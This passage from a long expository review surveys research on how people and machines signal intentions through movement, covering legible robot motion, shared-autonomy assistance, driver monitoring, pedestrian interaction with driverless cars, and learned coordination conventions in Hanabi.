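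For two of the squares, some routes made the goal clear earlier than others of the same length. People showing the goal took such a route on an average of 1.82 of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for people just doing the task. They did this even though arriving at the square would have revealed the goal anyway. They also swerved more often on the way to the third square, which the researchers' model had not predicted.

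A second experiment, with 60 new participants, gave people more to teach. A grid contained orange, purple and cyan tiles, and each color was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty. White tiles were always safe. People who were just doing the task took efficient routes to the goal, while people who were demonstrating it went out of their way to step on several safe colors and sometimes walked back and forth between them. On average, the demonstrators revisited tiles 1.38 times per round, compared with 0.10 times for the other group. A standard inverse reinforcement learning program, with no adjustment for teaching, learned the rewards better from the demonstrators' routes.

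The two groups earned about the same number of points because extra steps carried no penalty. The experiment therefore shows that people will signal when it takes little time, but not how much they would give up to do it. This gap matters for assistive arms, whose users may find every push tiring.

*Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) then tested whether showing helps human observers. New participants saw routes from the tile task and were asked which colors were safe. The odds of a correct answer were about 1.5 times higher for routes by people who had been showing. Telling observers that the demonstrator was trying to communicate raised the odds by a factor of only 1.14. Most of the benefit came from the demonstrator choosing a better route, and observers could get it without knowing that the route was meant to teach them.

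*Show or Tell?* compared demonstrations with language in a teaching game where teacher and learner did not always perceive the same things. This mismatch impaired language more than demonstrations, but demonstrations were less likely to convey nuance. A user therefore has some reason to push the joystick when the arm's camera has a different view of the scene, and to use words when the instruction is subtle.

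In all of these experiments, the audience was, or was supposed to be, another person. Malik and colleagues ran a pilot study in which 12 people cooked with two virtual robots. They told participants that one was a "student" that expected to be taught and the other an "observer" that would only watch. The student robot did better overall, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). It was clearly more successful in the hardest condition, which had five possible recipes. Ten participants preferred it. Many said they had behaved much the same way with both robots, and one described choosing ingredients that would quickly rule out the wrong recipes. This suggests that people may teach machines by default, but ten of the 12 participants had a technical background, and each task lasted only two turns.

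### Exaggerated reaches and wasted force

People also signal through the details of a movement, even when nobody has told them to communicate. Sacheli, Tidoni and colleagues (2013), in *Kinematics fingerprints of leader and follower role-taking during cooperative joint actions*, asked seven pairs of strangers to each grasp a bottle-shaped object at the same moment as their partner. The object was thin at the top and thick at the bottom. In each trial, one person heard a tone indicating which part to grasp. The other heard only "same" or "opposite" and had to work out the right grip from the first person's movement. The pairs could not talk, and they earned money for each successful trial.

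The person who knew the target moved more distinctively and with less variation, even though nobody had assigned roles or mentioned signaling. The followers tended to imitate the leader even when they were supposed to do the opposite, so a clear movement can also interfere with the follower's task.

Pezzulo and colleagues model this as a tradeoff. The leader chooses how much to exaggerate by adding up two penalties, one that grows as the movement departs from the natural one and another that shrinks as the partner becomes more likely to recognize the target. The model best fit data from a task of this kind, in which leaders raised their hand for high grasps and lowered it for low ones, when the amount of exaggeration changed during the reach. The leader may stop exaggerating because the partner has understood, or because deviations become riskier near the end, when the hand has to meet the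 bottle. The data don't separate these two explanations.

How a person should exaggerate a movement also depends on which other goals the partner might infer. In a simulation with three targets, Pezzulo and colleagues found that a movement to one target needed a larger and longer detour to distinguish it from one alternative than from the other. Similarly, a joystick user's exaggerated push to the left helps the software tell that the user wants the cup rather than the tissues, but it doesn't help if the alternative is a vase farther to the left.

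Signals can also build on earlier rounds. *Interactional leader–follower sensorimotor communication strategies during repetitive joint actions* (Candidi, Curioni and colleagues, 2015) found that leaders used the history of their interactions to shape their signals, and that signaling improved the pair's later performance. Followers' imitation depended more on what the leader was doing at that moment. Software that interprets each push in isolation would miss the part of the signal that depends on this history.

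When two people hold the same object, they can also communicate through force. In *Let the Force Be With Us* (2011), van der Wel, Knoblich and Sebanz asked people to swing a pole back and forth between two targets by pulling on cords on either side. Some people held both cords, while others worked in pairs with one cord each. Pairs pulled the cords against each other much more than individuals did, especially when the task required closer coordination, and they performed just as well. The researchers think pairs use this extra force to feel what their partner is doing. But pulling from both sides also steadies the pole, so some of the extra force may have been for control rather than communication.

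Force can convey a goal without any signaling. Takagi and colleagues reported in 2017 that people tracked a moving target better when a virtual elastic band linked their hand to a partner's. The data fitted a model in which each person infers the partner's target from the pull of the band and combines it with what they see. A robot programmed with this model helped people about as much as a human partner did. By the audience test from the first section, the pull is merely a leak if each person would have tracked the target the same way without a partner. The strength of the coupling also matters. *The role of haptic communication in dyadic collaborative object manipulation tasks* (2022) cites studies in which rigidly coupled pairs performed better than softly coupled ones and were more likely to take on different roles.

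### Likes and steering wheels

Far more people signal to recommendation systems than to robots. Pressing "like" on a song both expresses a reaction to it and affects what the system plays next. In 2024, Cen and colleagues tested whether people use such buttons strategically by building a music player and giving participants different descriptions of its algorithm. Participants told that it mainly used likes and dislikes pressed those buttons 1.9 times as often as those told that it mainly used listening time.

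The music had not changed, so the difference came from what people believed about the system. In a survey after the experiment, nearly half said they also try to steer recommendations in daily life. Some ignore things they like so that they won't get too many of them. Software that interprets this behavior literally would classify the content as disliked. A company's old data may also become misleading after it announces a new algorithm, because users start pressing the same buttons for different reasons.

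Driver assistance shows what can happen when a machine requires a signal. Many systems steer the car but require the driver to keep watching the road. Early ones checked this by measuring the torque the driver applied to the steering wheel. An attentive driver who holds the wheel lightly on a straight road may apply too little torque and set off a warning. Drivers learn to tug the wheel slightly, which does not help steer the car and indicates only that someone is there.

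After a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, the US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that torque on the steering wheel is a poor substitute for measuring attention, because a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road. People also found ways to fake the signal. In 2018, the US road safety regulator ordered a company to stop selling a weight that clips onto the wheel and imitates the pull of a hand.

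Carmakers have since turned to cameras that track the driver's head and eyes, often alongside sensors in the wheel. European Union rules require all new cars from July 2026 to have a system that warns drivers when they look away for too long. Drivers look at the road to drive, so the camera relies mostly on a leak, whereas the torque sensor relied on a signal that drivers often produced just for the machine. A clip-on weight can't imitate a gaze, but the camera still misses some lapses, since a driver can face the road while thinking about something else.

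### Expecting a teacher who isn't teaching

The same action can therefore come from someone who is teaching or from someone who is simply acting, and a designer often can't tell which. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which mistake is worse. In the simplified cup-and-tissues example, the average payoffs are:

| | Software assumes no teaching | Software assumes teaching |
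|---|---|---|
| Person teaches | 8 | 9.5 |
| Person doesn't teach | 7 | 5 |

If the software doesn't recognize that the person is teaching it, it still takes a left push as a sign that they want the cup, for a payoff of 9. After a straight push it waits unnecessarily, which lowers the payoff to 7. In the opposite mistake, the software assumes the person is teaching when they aren't. The person pushes straight whichever object they want, and the arm fetches the tissues every time without waiting for the push that would have corrected it, so it is wrong half the time.

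Milli and Dragan proved that the four payoffs have this order, apart from possible ties, in every game where the person and the machine share one payoff. The proof takes one step for each comparison:

- 9.5 is at least 8, because software that assumes teaching is the best response to a person who teaches.
- 8 is at least 7, because a person teaches only if this helps, or at least does no harm, with software that assumes no teaching.
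- 7 is at least 5, because software that assumes no teaching is the best response to a person who doesn't teach.

The simulations by Malik and colleagues fit this order. With four recipes and error-prone simulated people, the success rates were 97%, 75%, 48% and 41%.

Which assumption a designer should make depends on how many users teach, as well as on the theorem's comparison of the two mistakes. In the example, assuming that users teach gives the higher average payoff if more than four in seven of them (about 57%) do.

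Data from real people support that assumption less. Milli and Dragan used the demonstrations from the colored-tile experiment to measure how often software identified the right set of safe colors. Software that assumed teaching did slightly worse than software that didn't, even with people who were trying to teach, although the difference was not statistically significant. This is surprising because the teaching model predicted these people's behavior better than the alternative.

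Part of the explanation is that people differ. The teaching model was the better description for only 70% of the participants asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with this mix, the software that assumed teaching fell to 90% accuracy, while the other software was hardly affected. The software that assumed teaching was still the more accurate of the two, so real people must also depart from the model in ways that nobody has identified. A mixture of both models predicted people's behavior much better, but giving it to the software did not improve the software's guesses about the rewards.

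A more accurate model of behavior can even make those guesses worse. Milli and Dragan prove this with nine made-up observations, adapted here to the joystick. Three users want the cup, and two of them push left while one pushes straight. Six want the tissues, and two of them push straight while four push right. A model that matches these frequencies gives a straight push the same probability, one third, for both goals. If the software also assumes that both goals are equally common, a straight push leaves it undecided, although two of the three straight pushes came from people who wanted the tissues. A second model wrongly doubles the probability that someone who wants the tissues pushes straight. It predicts the nine pushes less accurately, but with it the software guesses the tissues after a straight push, which is right in two of the three cases.

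The second model does better only because its error offsets the wrong assumption about how common the goals are. With the correct proportions, the accurate model would outperform it. But designers rarely know the correct proportions, so they should test how well software infers goals as well as how well it predicts actions.

Milli and Dragan suggest building robots that are easier to teach instead of robots that assume more about their teachers. A simple interpretation that users can learn may work better than a sophisticated one that assumes behavior few users show. But the example by Lazarski and Fernández Fisac in the previous section shows that a simple interpretation is safe only if the user also has an action that the robot will interpret in time as "stop" or "not that one".

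## Can people read a machine's intentions from its movements?

A person watching a robot arm has the same problem as software reading a joystick, because one movement can suit several goals. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) defines motion as legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently, and as predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. For example, a hasty scrawl in someone's diary is predictable because friends would expect it, but they may not be able to read it.

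### How to measure legibility

The measure assumes that observers expect robots to move efficiently. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, write C for the cost that an observer expects the robot to keep low, such as the length of its path. The most predictable path has the lowest C. To infer a goal, the observer works out how far the robot would have gone out of its way for each candidate:

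P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(goal) × e^(−detour).

The detour is the cost of the path so far, plus the lowest cost of finishing from there, minus the lowest cost of the whole trip. The symbol ∝ means that the observer then rescales the results to add up to 1. A path's legibility is the average probability of the true goal G* over the whole movement,

legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt,

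where the weight f(t) shrinks over time, so early clarity counts for more.

Suppose the cup is 40 centimeters ahead of the gripper and 5 to the left, and the tissues are 40 ahead and 5 to the right. Both goals are equally likely at the start, and C is the path length in centimeters. If the gripper heads straight for the cup, an observer gives the cup a probability of only 60% after a quarter of the way. If the gripper first moves to a point 10 centimeters ahead and 5 to the left, the observer gives the cup 84% at that point. The whole path is less than a centimeter longer than the straight one.

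How much a bend helps depends on the other objects on the table. For the middle of three objects, the direct path is the most legible, because a bend to either side would suggest a neighboring object. A legible path can also pass closer to an obstacle than an observer would expect. This happens in one of Dragan and Srinivasa's simulations, where the closer path makes it clearer which of the two goals the robot is heading for. A legible path to the cup could bring the gripper closer to the hidden glass in the same way.

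Dragan and Srinivasa tested the definitions online with 432 people, using videos of a dot, a two-armed robot and a human reaching for one of two objects. Some participants stopped the video as soon as they knew the goal. On a score that rewards early correct answers, exaggerated paths averaged 6.75 and direct paths 5.73, compared with 2.5 for random guesses. The effect was real but small, since the choice of path accounted for about 2% of the variation in scores.

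Other participants imagined a path and then rated how well the video matched it. The direct path matched better for the dot and the human, but not for the robot. The researchers asked five more people what they expected the robot to do and got five different answers. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. A designer who doesn't know what users expect can't calculate C accurately.

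The formula also sets no upper limit on exaggeration. In the example, every further centimeter to the left makes the cup a little more probable, but a real observer would eventually become unsure what the arm was doing. To find the limit, Dragan and Srinivasa showed people seven increasingly exaggerated paths. Scores rose and then leveled off. In a follow-up, 90 people had to answer halfway through the movement. They were more confident after a moderately exaggerated path than after a direct or an extreme one, and those who saw the extreme path were more likely to think that the dot was heading for neither object. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore cap the path's cost and call the permitted range a trust region.

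These experiments isolate the effect of a path's shape well. But the viewers had nothing to do except guess, and they knew which two objects were possible.

### An arm that shows what it has inferred

In shared autonomy, the robot arm's motion can only show what the software has inferred about the user's goal, because the arm has no goal of its own. The user may need to correct that inference. Liu and colleagues adapted legibility to this case. Their software scores one small movement at a time, because it can't plan a whole path in advance when the user may push the joystick at any moment.

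For this it reuses the model with which it interprets the joystick. Let π(a | s, θ) be the probability that a user who wants object θ would make movement a when the gripper is at position s. This is the Boltzmann model again, with progress toward the object minus effort as the expected value. If θ* is the goal that the software considers most likely, the legibility of the arm's own movement a is

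L(a) = log π(a | s, θ*) − log max π(a | s, θ),

where the maximum is over all the other goals. This is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. A score of zero means that the movement would suit some other goal equally well, and a negative score means that it would suit another goal better. The arm makes the movement with the highest value of

λL(a) + Q(a),

where Q(a) is minus the distance that would remain to θ*, and λ is the weight on legibility. At λ = 0, the arm takes the shortest path.

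In the example of the cup and the tissues, with distance in centimeters and β = 1, the arm's best first movement points 7 degrees left of straight ahead at λ = 0, 21 degrees at λ = 1, 54 degrees at λ = 5 and 69 degrees at λ = 10. Liu and colleagues' software searches only directions within a cone around the direct one, which could rule out the larger angles. The same λ can produce a gentle bend on one robot and a sharp one on another, because its effect depends on the units and on β.

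A second rule determines how much control the arm gets. With Liu and colleagues' settings, the user's command has the weight

w = 0.6 − 0.4αγ,

and the arm's command has the weight 1 − w. The factor α rises from 0 to 1 as the software's confidence in θ* rises from 60% to 100%. The factor γ rises from 0 to 1 as the distance to the object falls from 80% to 10% of the size of the workspace. At 90% confidence and a distance of 45%, α is 0.75 and γ is 0.5, so w is 0.45. Close to the object and at full confidence, w falls to 0.2.

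Liu and colleagues say that this rule preserves full user control when confidence is low, but even then the arm's command has a weight of 0.4. If the user lets go of the joystick, the arm takes over completely, however unsure the software is. L(a) doesn't depend on confidence either, so the arm makes the same distinctive movement whether its software only slightly favors the cup or is certain. The user can notice the difference only from how strongly the arm pulls.

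Liu and colleagues first tried this on a screen. Twenty people used a game controller to steer a dot toward one of two targets that lay in almost the same direction. Halfway through each trial, the program paused and asked whether the robot had understood them and which target it had inferred. Each setting had 100 such trials, and participants later rated the settings on ten-point scales:

| | Standard (λ = 0) | Medium (λ = 5) | High (λ = 10) |
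|---|---|---|---|
| Said the robot had understood them | 38% | 96% | 99% |
| Identified the inferred target | 54% | 96% | 99% |
| How intuitive the robot was | 3.90 | 6.70 | 8.35 |
| How well they collaborated | 4.25 | 7.00 | 6.95 |

With standard assistance, participants correctly named the inferred target little more than half the time. Medium legibility produced nearly all the improvement, and the high setting didn't significantly reduce joystick effort further. Some participants found the robot too assertive at the high setting and preferred the medium one, even though its motion was slightly less clear.

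The 96% and 99% figures may overstate how well people read the motion. Participants knew which target they wanted, so whenever the robot pursued that target, they could have named it correctly just by assuming that the robot had identified it. Trials in which the software was programmed to pursue the wrong target would have shown whether participants were reading the motion or relying on that assumption.

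In the second study, 15 people used a real six-jointed arm to reach for one of two small boxes that stood 8 centimeters apart. Compared with standard assistance, legible motion reduced the average joystick input by 27% but lengthened the task by 12%, from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds. Because the task took longer, the total amount of pushing fell by less, roughly 18%. That still seems worthwhile for someone who finds every push tiring. For safety reasons, Liu and colleagues didn't stop the arm to ask questions, so this study doesn't show whether people had correctly read the inferred goal.

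Neither study tested what happens when the software is confident but wrong, a gap Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Legible motion should help users notice the mistake sooner, but the control rule makes it harder to correct. Suppose the gripper is close to the wrong object and w is 0.2. If the arm and the user have the same maximum speed and the user pushes the opposite way as hard as possible, the gripper still moves toward the wrong object at 60% of full speed until the pushes change the software's estimate. Users who have learned to let go once the arm moves decisively may not push at all.

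### When is a clearer path worth the delay?

*Teammates, Am I Clear?* (Faria, Melo and Paiva, 2025) studied this tradeoff in simulated teams. A leader and a follower had to collect six items of food on a grid, and both had to reach an item to pick it up. Only the leader knew the right order, so the follower inferred the next item from the leader's moves. On grids of 10 by 10 squares or more, a follower with a legible leader identified each item about 8 to 17 steps sooner, and the team finished significantly faster. On the smallest grid, legibility made almost no difference to the finishing time.

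Legibility was less useful when the targets could run away. Two simulated hunters had to surround seven prey in a set order. On a 10 by 10 grid, a legible leader reduced the average time from about 113 steps to 90, but on larger grids, teams with and without a legible leader were equally fast. Faria and colleagues suspect that a leader that goes straight for the prey gives them less chance to cluster, which makes up for its less informative path.

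These simulations involved no people. The follower interpreted every move with Bayes' rule, which a person might not do, so the results show when early information is valuable to a team but not whether a human teammate would extract it. Machines can also learn codes that work well between them but that people can't read at all, as the next section describes.

People who share a space with a robot also have to keep moving while they interpret it. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, asked 45 people to walk back and forth along a hallway 2 meters wide while a wheeled robot came toward them. The robot used five different steering methods. For each, the researchers calculated how long before the closest approach a comfortable gap was secure, in the sense that the two would pass at least 0.8 meters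 apart if both kept their current velocity. They also estimated how much of the avoidance the robot did:

| What the robot's motion emphasized | Gap secure before closest approach | Robot's share of the avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| The passing side already emerging from both parties' motion | 1.63 s | 23% |
| A passing side chosen to fit the person's likely choice | 1.16 s | 19% |
| A passing side fixed at random | 1.22 s | 18% |
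| Nothing (it only avoided collisions) | 0.28 s | 14% |
| Its destination | 0.08 s | 9% |

Emphasizing the destination was useless here because a robot in a hallway is obviously heading for the other end, and the shortest path there is already the most legible one. The pedestrian needs to know which side the robot will pass on. Legibility therefore helps only if the designer has chosen to convey what the person needs to know. For the robot arm, the user may care less about which object the arm is reaching for than about whether it will avoid the glass.

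Keeping to the customary side does not alone explain why the better robots did well, because the robot with the random side passed on the customary side in only 51% of encounters and still secured a gap much earlier than the robot that only avoided collisions. But a robot can secure a gap by swerving even if the person hasn't noticed the swerve. The robots that signaled a side also did more of the avoiding, which may be part of the reason people walked more smoothly near them. Participants' ratings of how quickly they could tell where the robot wanted to go did not differ significantly between methods, though this question fits a destination better than a passing side.

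Goyal and colleagues then had another 45 people walk the hallway while answering questions about a recording on their phones. The two adaptive methods still secured a gap 2.35 and 1.78 seconds before the closest approach, compared with 0.81 seconds for plain collision avoidance. Participants' opinions of the methods no longer differed significantly, so questionnaires alone would not have shown the benefit.

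### Motion compared with lights and words

A robot could also announce what it is about to do. Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, showed 210 people short videos of Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, and asked what it would do next. Viewers chose among six answers, so random guessing would be right about 17% of the time. Their accuracy was about:

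- 14% without any signal
- 44% when the robot leaned, crouched or moved its limbs
- 58% with indicator lights
- 82% with speech
- 88% with text on the robot's body

This comparison favors words because the text for a left turn was "TURNING LEFT" and one of the possible answers was "Turn Left", while nobody had optimized the robot's movements for legibility. Leaning or crouching also does little to move a robot along its route, so it is more like a gesture than like the arm's wide bend. The study shows that a clear label is easier to understand than improvised body language, but it didn't compare a label with a well-planned path.

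Body language made viewers more accurate but slightly less confident. Their confidence averaged 4.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.7 without any signal. Adding matching signals to speech or text did not make viewers more accurate. In some videos the signals conflicted, for example when the text indicated a right turn and the body twisted to the left. Conflicts lowered confidence, and did so more when body language contradicted an explicit signal than when two explicit signals contradicted each other. But confidence didn't fall below the level without any signal, and differences in trust were not statistically significant. This is a little worrying, because people have good reason to be unsure when they see a robot contradict itself.

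Videos may also make signals look clearer than they are in person. *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues, 2026) tested explicit messages both online and in a Munich science museum. A wheeled robot communicated through either a strip of lights or a small humanoid robot that rode on top, spoke and gestured. Across all messages, people chose the right meaning 65% of the time in the online survey (97 people) and 35% of the time in the museum (139 people). Museum visitors also watched in groups of 5 to 30, so physical presence may not explain the whole drop. But the drop is large enough that Cohen and colleagues' percentages probably wouldn't hold on a real sidewalk.

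The best channel also depended on the message. For a left turn, 77% of people understood speech and gestures, but only 33% understood lights that imitated a car's turn signal. When something blocked the robot's path, 77% recognized an error from flashing red lights, 54% from speech and gestures, and 28% from gestures alone. People already associate red lights with faults, so they didn't need to learn the signal. Schreiter and colleagues didn't test a robot that signaled only through its path, so their results can't show whether motion would lose as much clarity outside the laboratory.

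### Reading cars in traffic

Pedestrians and drivers can rarely talk to each other at a crosswalk, so each tries to interpret the other's movements, as *Gentlemen on the Road* (2020) points out. Automated cars seem harder to interpret. The ten participants in *What Is the Gaze Behavior of Pedestrians* (2020) mostly or fully understood the intentions of a manually driven vehicle, but their ratings for an automated one were mostly between "neutral" and "mostly understood". A human driver can also make eye contact, so this difference may not come from the vehicle's motion.

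People also draw conclusions from a machine's movements that its designer may not have intended. Participants in a virtual-reality study, *Advancing VR Simulators for Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2024), often assumed that a car that didn't yield had failed to detect them. One found it disconcerting when a car stopped for no clear reason. *Walking with Robots* (2026) describes the same ambiguity on real roads, where people can be unsure whether a self-driving car has stopped to yield to them. Interviews and videos like these can reveal misunderstandings, but not how common they are.

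A car may also detect a pedestrian and still drive on. The Washington Post reporter Geoffrey Fowler stepped onto a marked crosswalk in San Francisco to see whether Waymo's driverless taxis would stop. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that he recorded more than a dozen in one week that didn't. According to a summary on Slashdot, Waymo says its cars judge whether people seem about to cross or are just standing around. A car might also not stop if the cars next to it don't yield.

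If the cars work this way, their software may classify a pedestrian who pauses to find out what a car will do as someone who doesn't want to cross. The car then keeps its speed, and the pedestrian concludes that it hasn't seen them. Fowler's test involved one person, so it can't establish how often this happens, but it shows why a designer has to consider what people do while they are still trying to read the machine.

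Studies differ on whether pedestrians or automated vehicles give way. *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (2026) reports that pedestrians yielded more often to automated vehicles than to human-driven ones, perhaps because they were unsure how the automated vehicles would respond. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 people each made 20 crossings, and pedestrians won 57% of the contested encounters. These findings may be compatible, since pedestrians have reason to hang back when they can't tell what a car will do and to push ahead when they expect it to brake. Participants in a supervised experiment may also take risks that they would avoid on a street.

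A car can counter this by using its position to show that it intends to go. William Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, saw a Waymo creep forward before a pedestrian had finished crossing, according to WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets*. Waymo says it wants its cars to be assertive so that they fit in with other traffic and are more predictable. Creeping forward shows the pedestrian what the car will do next, but it can also hurry them. A later section considers motion designed to steer people.

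Waymo's cars also signal explicitly, with icons on the sensor dome that tell pedestrians when the car is yielding (Waymo, 2024). Phil Koopman, who studies automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that the cars should stop conspicuously for anyone standing on a marked crosswalk, which might encourage other drivers to stop too. Misreading a stop is also less dangerous than misreading an icon, because a car that stays stopped won't hit anyone, while a pedestrian who misreads an icon might step in front of a moving car.

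## When does an efficient signal become unreadable?

In Witsenhausen's problem, moving the gripper to +4 or −4 centimeters cuts the expected cost from 0.96 to about 0.37. That figure assumes that the arm's software is programmed to expect those two positions. It doesn't apply if the software assumes that the person left the gripper alone.

### A good code with the wrong reader

For an untouched gripper, the best estimate of its position is 25/26 of the reading, because the starting position has variance 25 and the noise has variance 1. The arm now applies this estimate to a gripper that is really at +4 or −4. The distance left over is

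u₀ − (25/26)(u₀ + e) = u₀/26 − 25e/26.

The square of u₀ is always 16 and the square of e averages 1, so the expected squared miss is (16 + 625)/676 ≈ 0.948. The person's effort adds 0.363, for a total of 1.31. The team would have done better if the person had not signaled.

The arm misses by slightly less than it would have with an untouched gripper (0.948 versus 0.962). Nearly all of the loss is the effort the person put into a signal that went unread.

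Tuning the estimate doesn't help much. An arm that has measured the spread of the gripper's positions would multiply its reading by 16/17, but the total would still be 1.30. As Zhu and Başar point out, a nonlinear signal relies on the distribution's shape as well as its variance, and multiplying by a fixed number doesn't use the shape.

The opposite mistake is much worse. If the person does nothing and the arm expects the code, the arm moves the gripper 4 centimeters whatever its distance from the middle. A gripper that started at 12 ends up at 8, and one that started at 0.5 usually ends up at −3.5. The four combinations have these expected costs:

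| | Arm assumes an untouched gripper | Arm assumes the +4/−4 code |
|---|---|---|
| Person does nothing | 0.96 | 9.70 |
| Person uses the code | 1.31 | 0.37 |

The person and the arm gain from the code only if both use it. If the arm might have either policy, the person should signal whenever the chance that it uses the code is above about 4%, because doing nothing works out so badly with an arm that uses it. An arm that must always interpret the person's actions the same way should use the code only if the person uses it more than 90% of the time.

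### Two codes that are equally good

Simple policies can fail in the same way. The two best linear policies, which move the gripper 4% or 96% of the way to the middle, are equally good if the arm expects the one the person uses. If the person moves it 4% and the arm expects 96%, each leaves the job to the other and the cost is 21.1. In the reverse case, the cost is 1.84. A designer who wants both parties to use the best linear policy therefore needs to tell them which of the two to use.

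*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer et al., 2021) uses a small game to isolate the problem. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. The team scores 10 points for a right guess and −10 for a wrong one. Alice can turn on a light at no penalty, lose 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal, or end the game for 1 point. Bob can also decline to guess, for 0.5 points.

"Light on means cat" and "light on means dog" are both perfect codes, each worth 10 if both people use it. Two strangers who each pick one at random and always guess will average 0, because a mismatch loses 10. Removing the barrier guarantees 5, so the light is better only if the chance that both use the same code is above 75%.

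### Jumps, merged cases and memory

The +4/−4 rule is also hard to learn by watching. Two grippers that start a millimeter on either side of the middle end up 8 centimeters apart. Someone who has seen a gripper go from 3 to 4 and from −3 to −4 would probably expect one that starts in the middle to stay there.

The rule also sends the gripper to the same place whether it starts at 1 or 9. If the person leaves the gripper alone, the arm can estimate the starting point with a mean squared error of 0.96. Under the code, the error is 9.08 even with a perfect view of the final position. The arm doesn't need the starting point, but people would need it to work out later why the gripper was pushed.

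To read an efficient signal, a person has to remember the code behind it. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which proposed a card game as a test for cooperative AI, notes that people can't practically memorize nuanced policies or expect others to. People also reason only a few steps deep about each other's thinking, while a code that machines learn in training may depend on a much longer chain of reasoning.

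### When the two parties measure from different places

A code can fail even when both parties know it perfectly. In *The role of common "context" in signaling*, Grover and Langbort (2011) changed Witsenhausen's problem so that the arm's zero point differs from the person's by an unknown offset of up to *a* centimeters. The noise never exceeds 1 centimeter, and the arm and the person act as a team to minimize the worst-case cost.

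The agreed positions now have to be 2(1 + a) apart instead of 2, so the person pushes at most 1 + a. The arm identifies the right position but measures it from the wrong zero, so it misses by up to a. The cost is at most

k²(1 + a)² + a²,

compared with 1 if the person does nothing and the arm follows its reading. With k = 0.2, the code's cost is 0.04 when the zero points agree and 0.34 when they may differ by half a centimeter. Above about 0.92 centimeters, it is no better than doing nothing. Grover and Langbort proved that when the offset can exceed the noise, no code of any kind beats doing nothing. The offset and the noise can cancel in the arm's reading, so the arm can't detect an offset of up to 1 centimeter.

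Repeated rounds fix this if both parties learn the total cost after each one. The person subtracts their own effort from the total, which leaves the square of the offset. This gives the offset's size but not its direction. In the next round, the person shifts all the agreed positions one way by that amount. If the resulting cost shows a miss of twice the offset, they shift the positions the other way from then on.

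For large offsets, the team spaces the positions 4 centimeters apart. The person then learns the offset only up to a multiple of 4 centimeters, but that is enough to line up the positions. Grover and Langbort's bound on the total cost over n rounds is 4k²n + 16. With k = 0.2, this is lower than the worst-case cost of never signaling from the twentieth round onward. Few users of a robot arm get an exact score after every movement, so real repairs would probably take longer.

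### Private codes in a card game

Researchers have studied these failures most closely in Hanabi, a cooperative game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. The team builds five stacks, one per color, each in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or spends one of eight tokens to point out every card of one color or number in the partner's hand. A third wrong play ends the game.

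Hint tokens are scarce, so good players give hints a second meaning. If partners point out a card's color only when that card is ready to play, "this card is green" also means "play it". The timing of a hint, a discard, and the absence of a warning can convey information in the same way.

Agents that practice only with copies of themselves, a method called self-play, invent such conventions without anyone choosing them. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) tested a leading method of the time. Its agents averaged 23.97 points with their training partners but 2.52 with agents from separate training runs. One agent hinted the fifth color to mean "discard your first card", but its new partner read the hint as "play your second card".

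Other-Play removes codes that depend on interchangeable labels. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and get a reward only if they pick the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Self-play settles on one of the nine, but strangers have no way to agree on which, so they match only a ninth of the time. The tenth lever has a smaller reward, but both strangers can choose it independently because it is unique.

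Formally, let J be a team's expected score and φ a relabeling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping red and blue throughout. Other-Play looks for the policies π¹ and π² that maximize

the average over all φ of J(π¹, φ(π²)).

In Other-Play training, each agent sees the colors shuffled differently, so a convention like "blue means play your second card" doesn't help them score. This training raised the average score between separately trained agents from 2.52 to 15.32, and to 22.07 when the agents also learned to predict which of their own cards were playable. Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with each type of agent, averaging 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent.

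Some private codes survive Other-Play training because they don't depend on which color is which. For example, one agent trained this way used a hint of any color to mean "play your fifth card".

### Taking past actions at face value

Off-Belief Learning also blocks these codes. It trains an agent to interpret past actions as if the players had followed a fixed policy, π₀, while assuming that everyone will follow the policy it is learning, π₁, from now on. If π₀ picks actions at random, then when a partner points out a green card, the agent infers only that the card is green.

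In the game with the cat and the dog, Bob learns nothing from a light that Alice might have switched on at random, but if she removes the barrier, he can see the animal whatever her reason was. The agents therefore remove the barrier and score 5. Simply training them with a random partner would not produce this result, because Bob would guess at random even with the animal in view, so Alice would do best to end the game and score 1.

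Hu and colleagues proved that, for a given π₀ and a fixed amount of randomness in the agent's choices, this procedure has exactly one solution, so separate training runs should arrive at compatible policies. They then repeated it, using each policy as the π₀ for the next. A level-2 agent assumes that its partner shares useful facts the way a level-1 agent would, and so on upward. Conventions come back, but in an order that everyone using the method can reproduce:

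| Training method | With its own partner | With separately trained agents | With a program imitating people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

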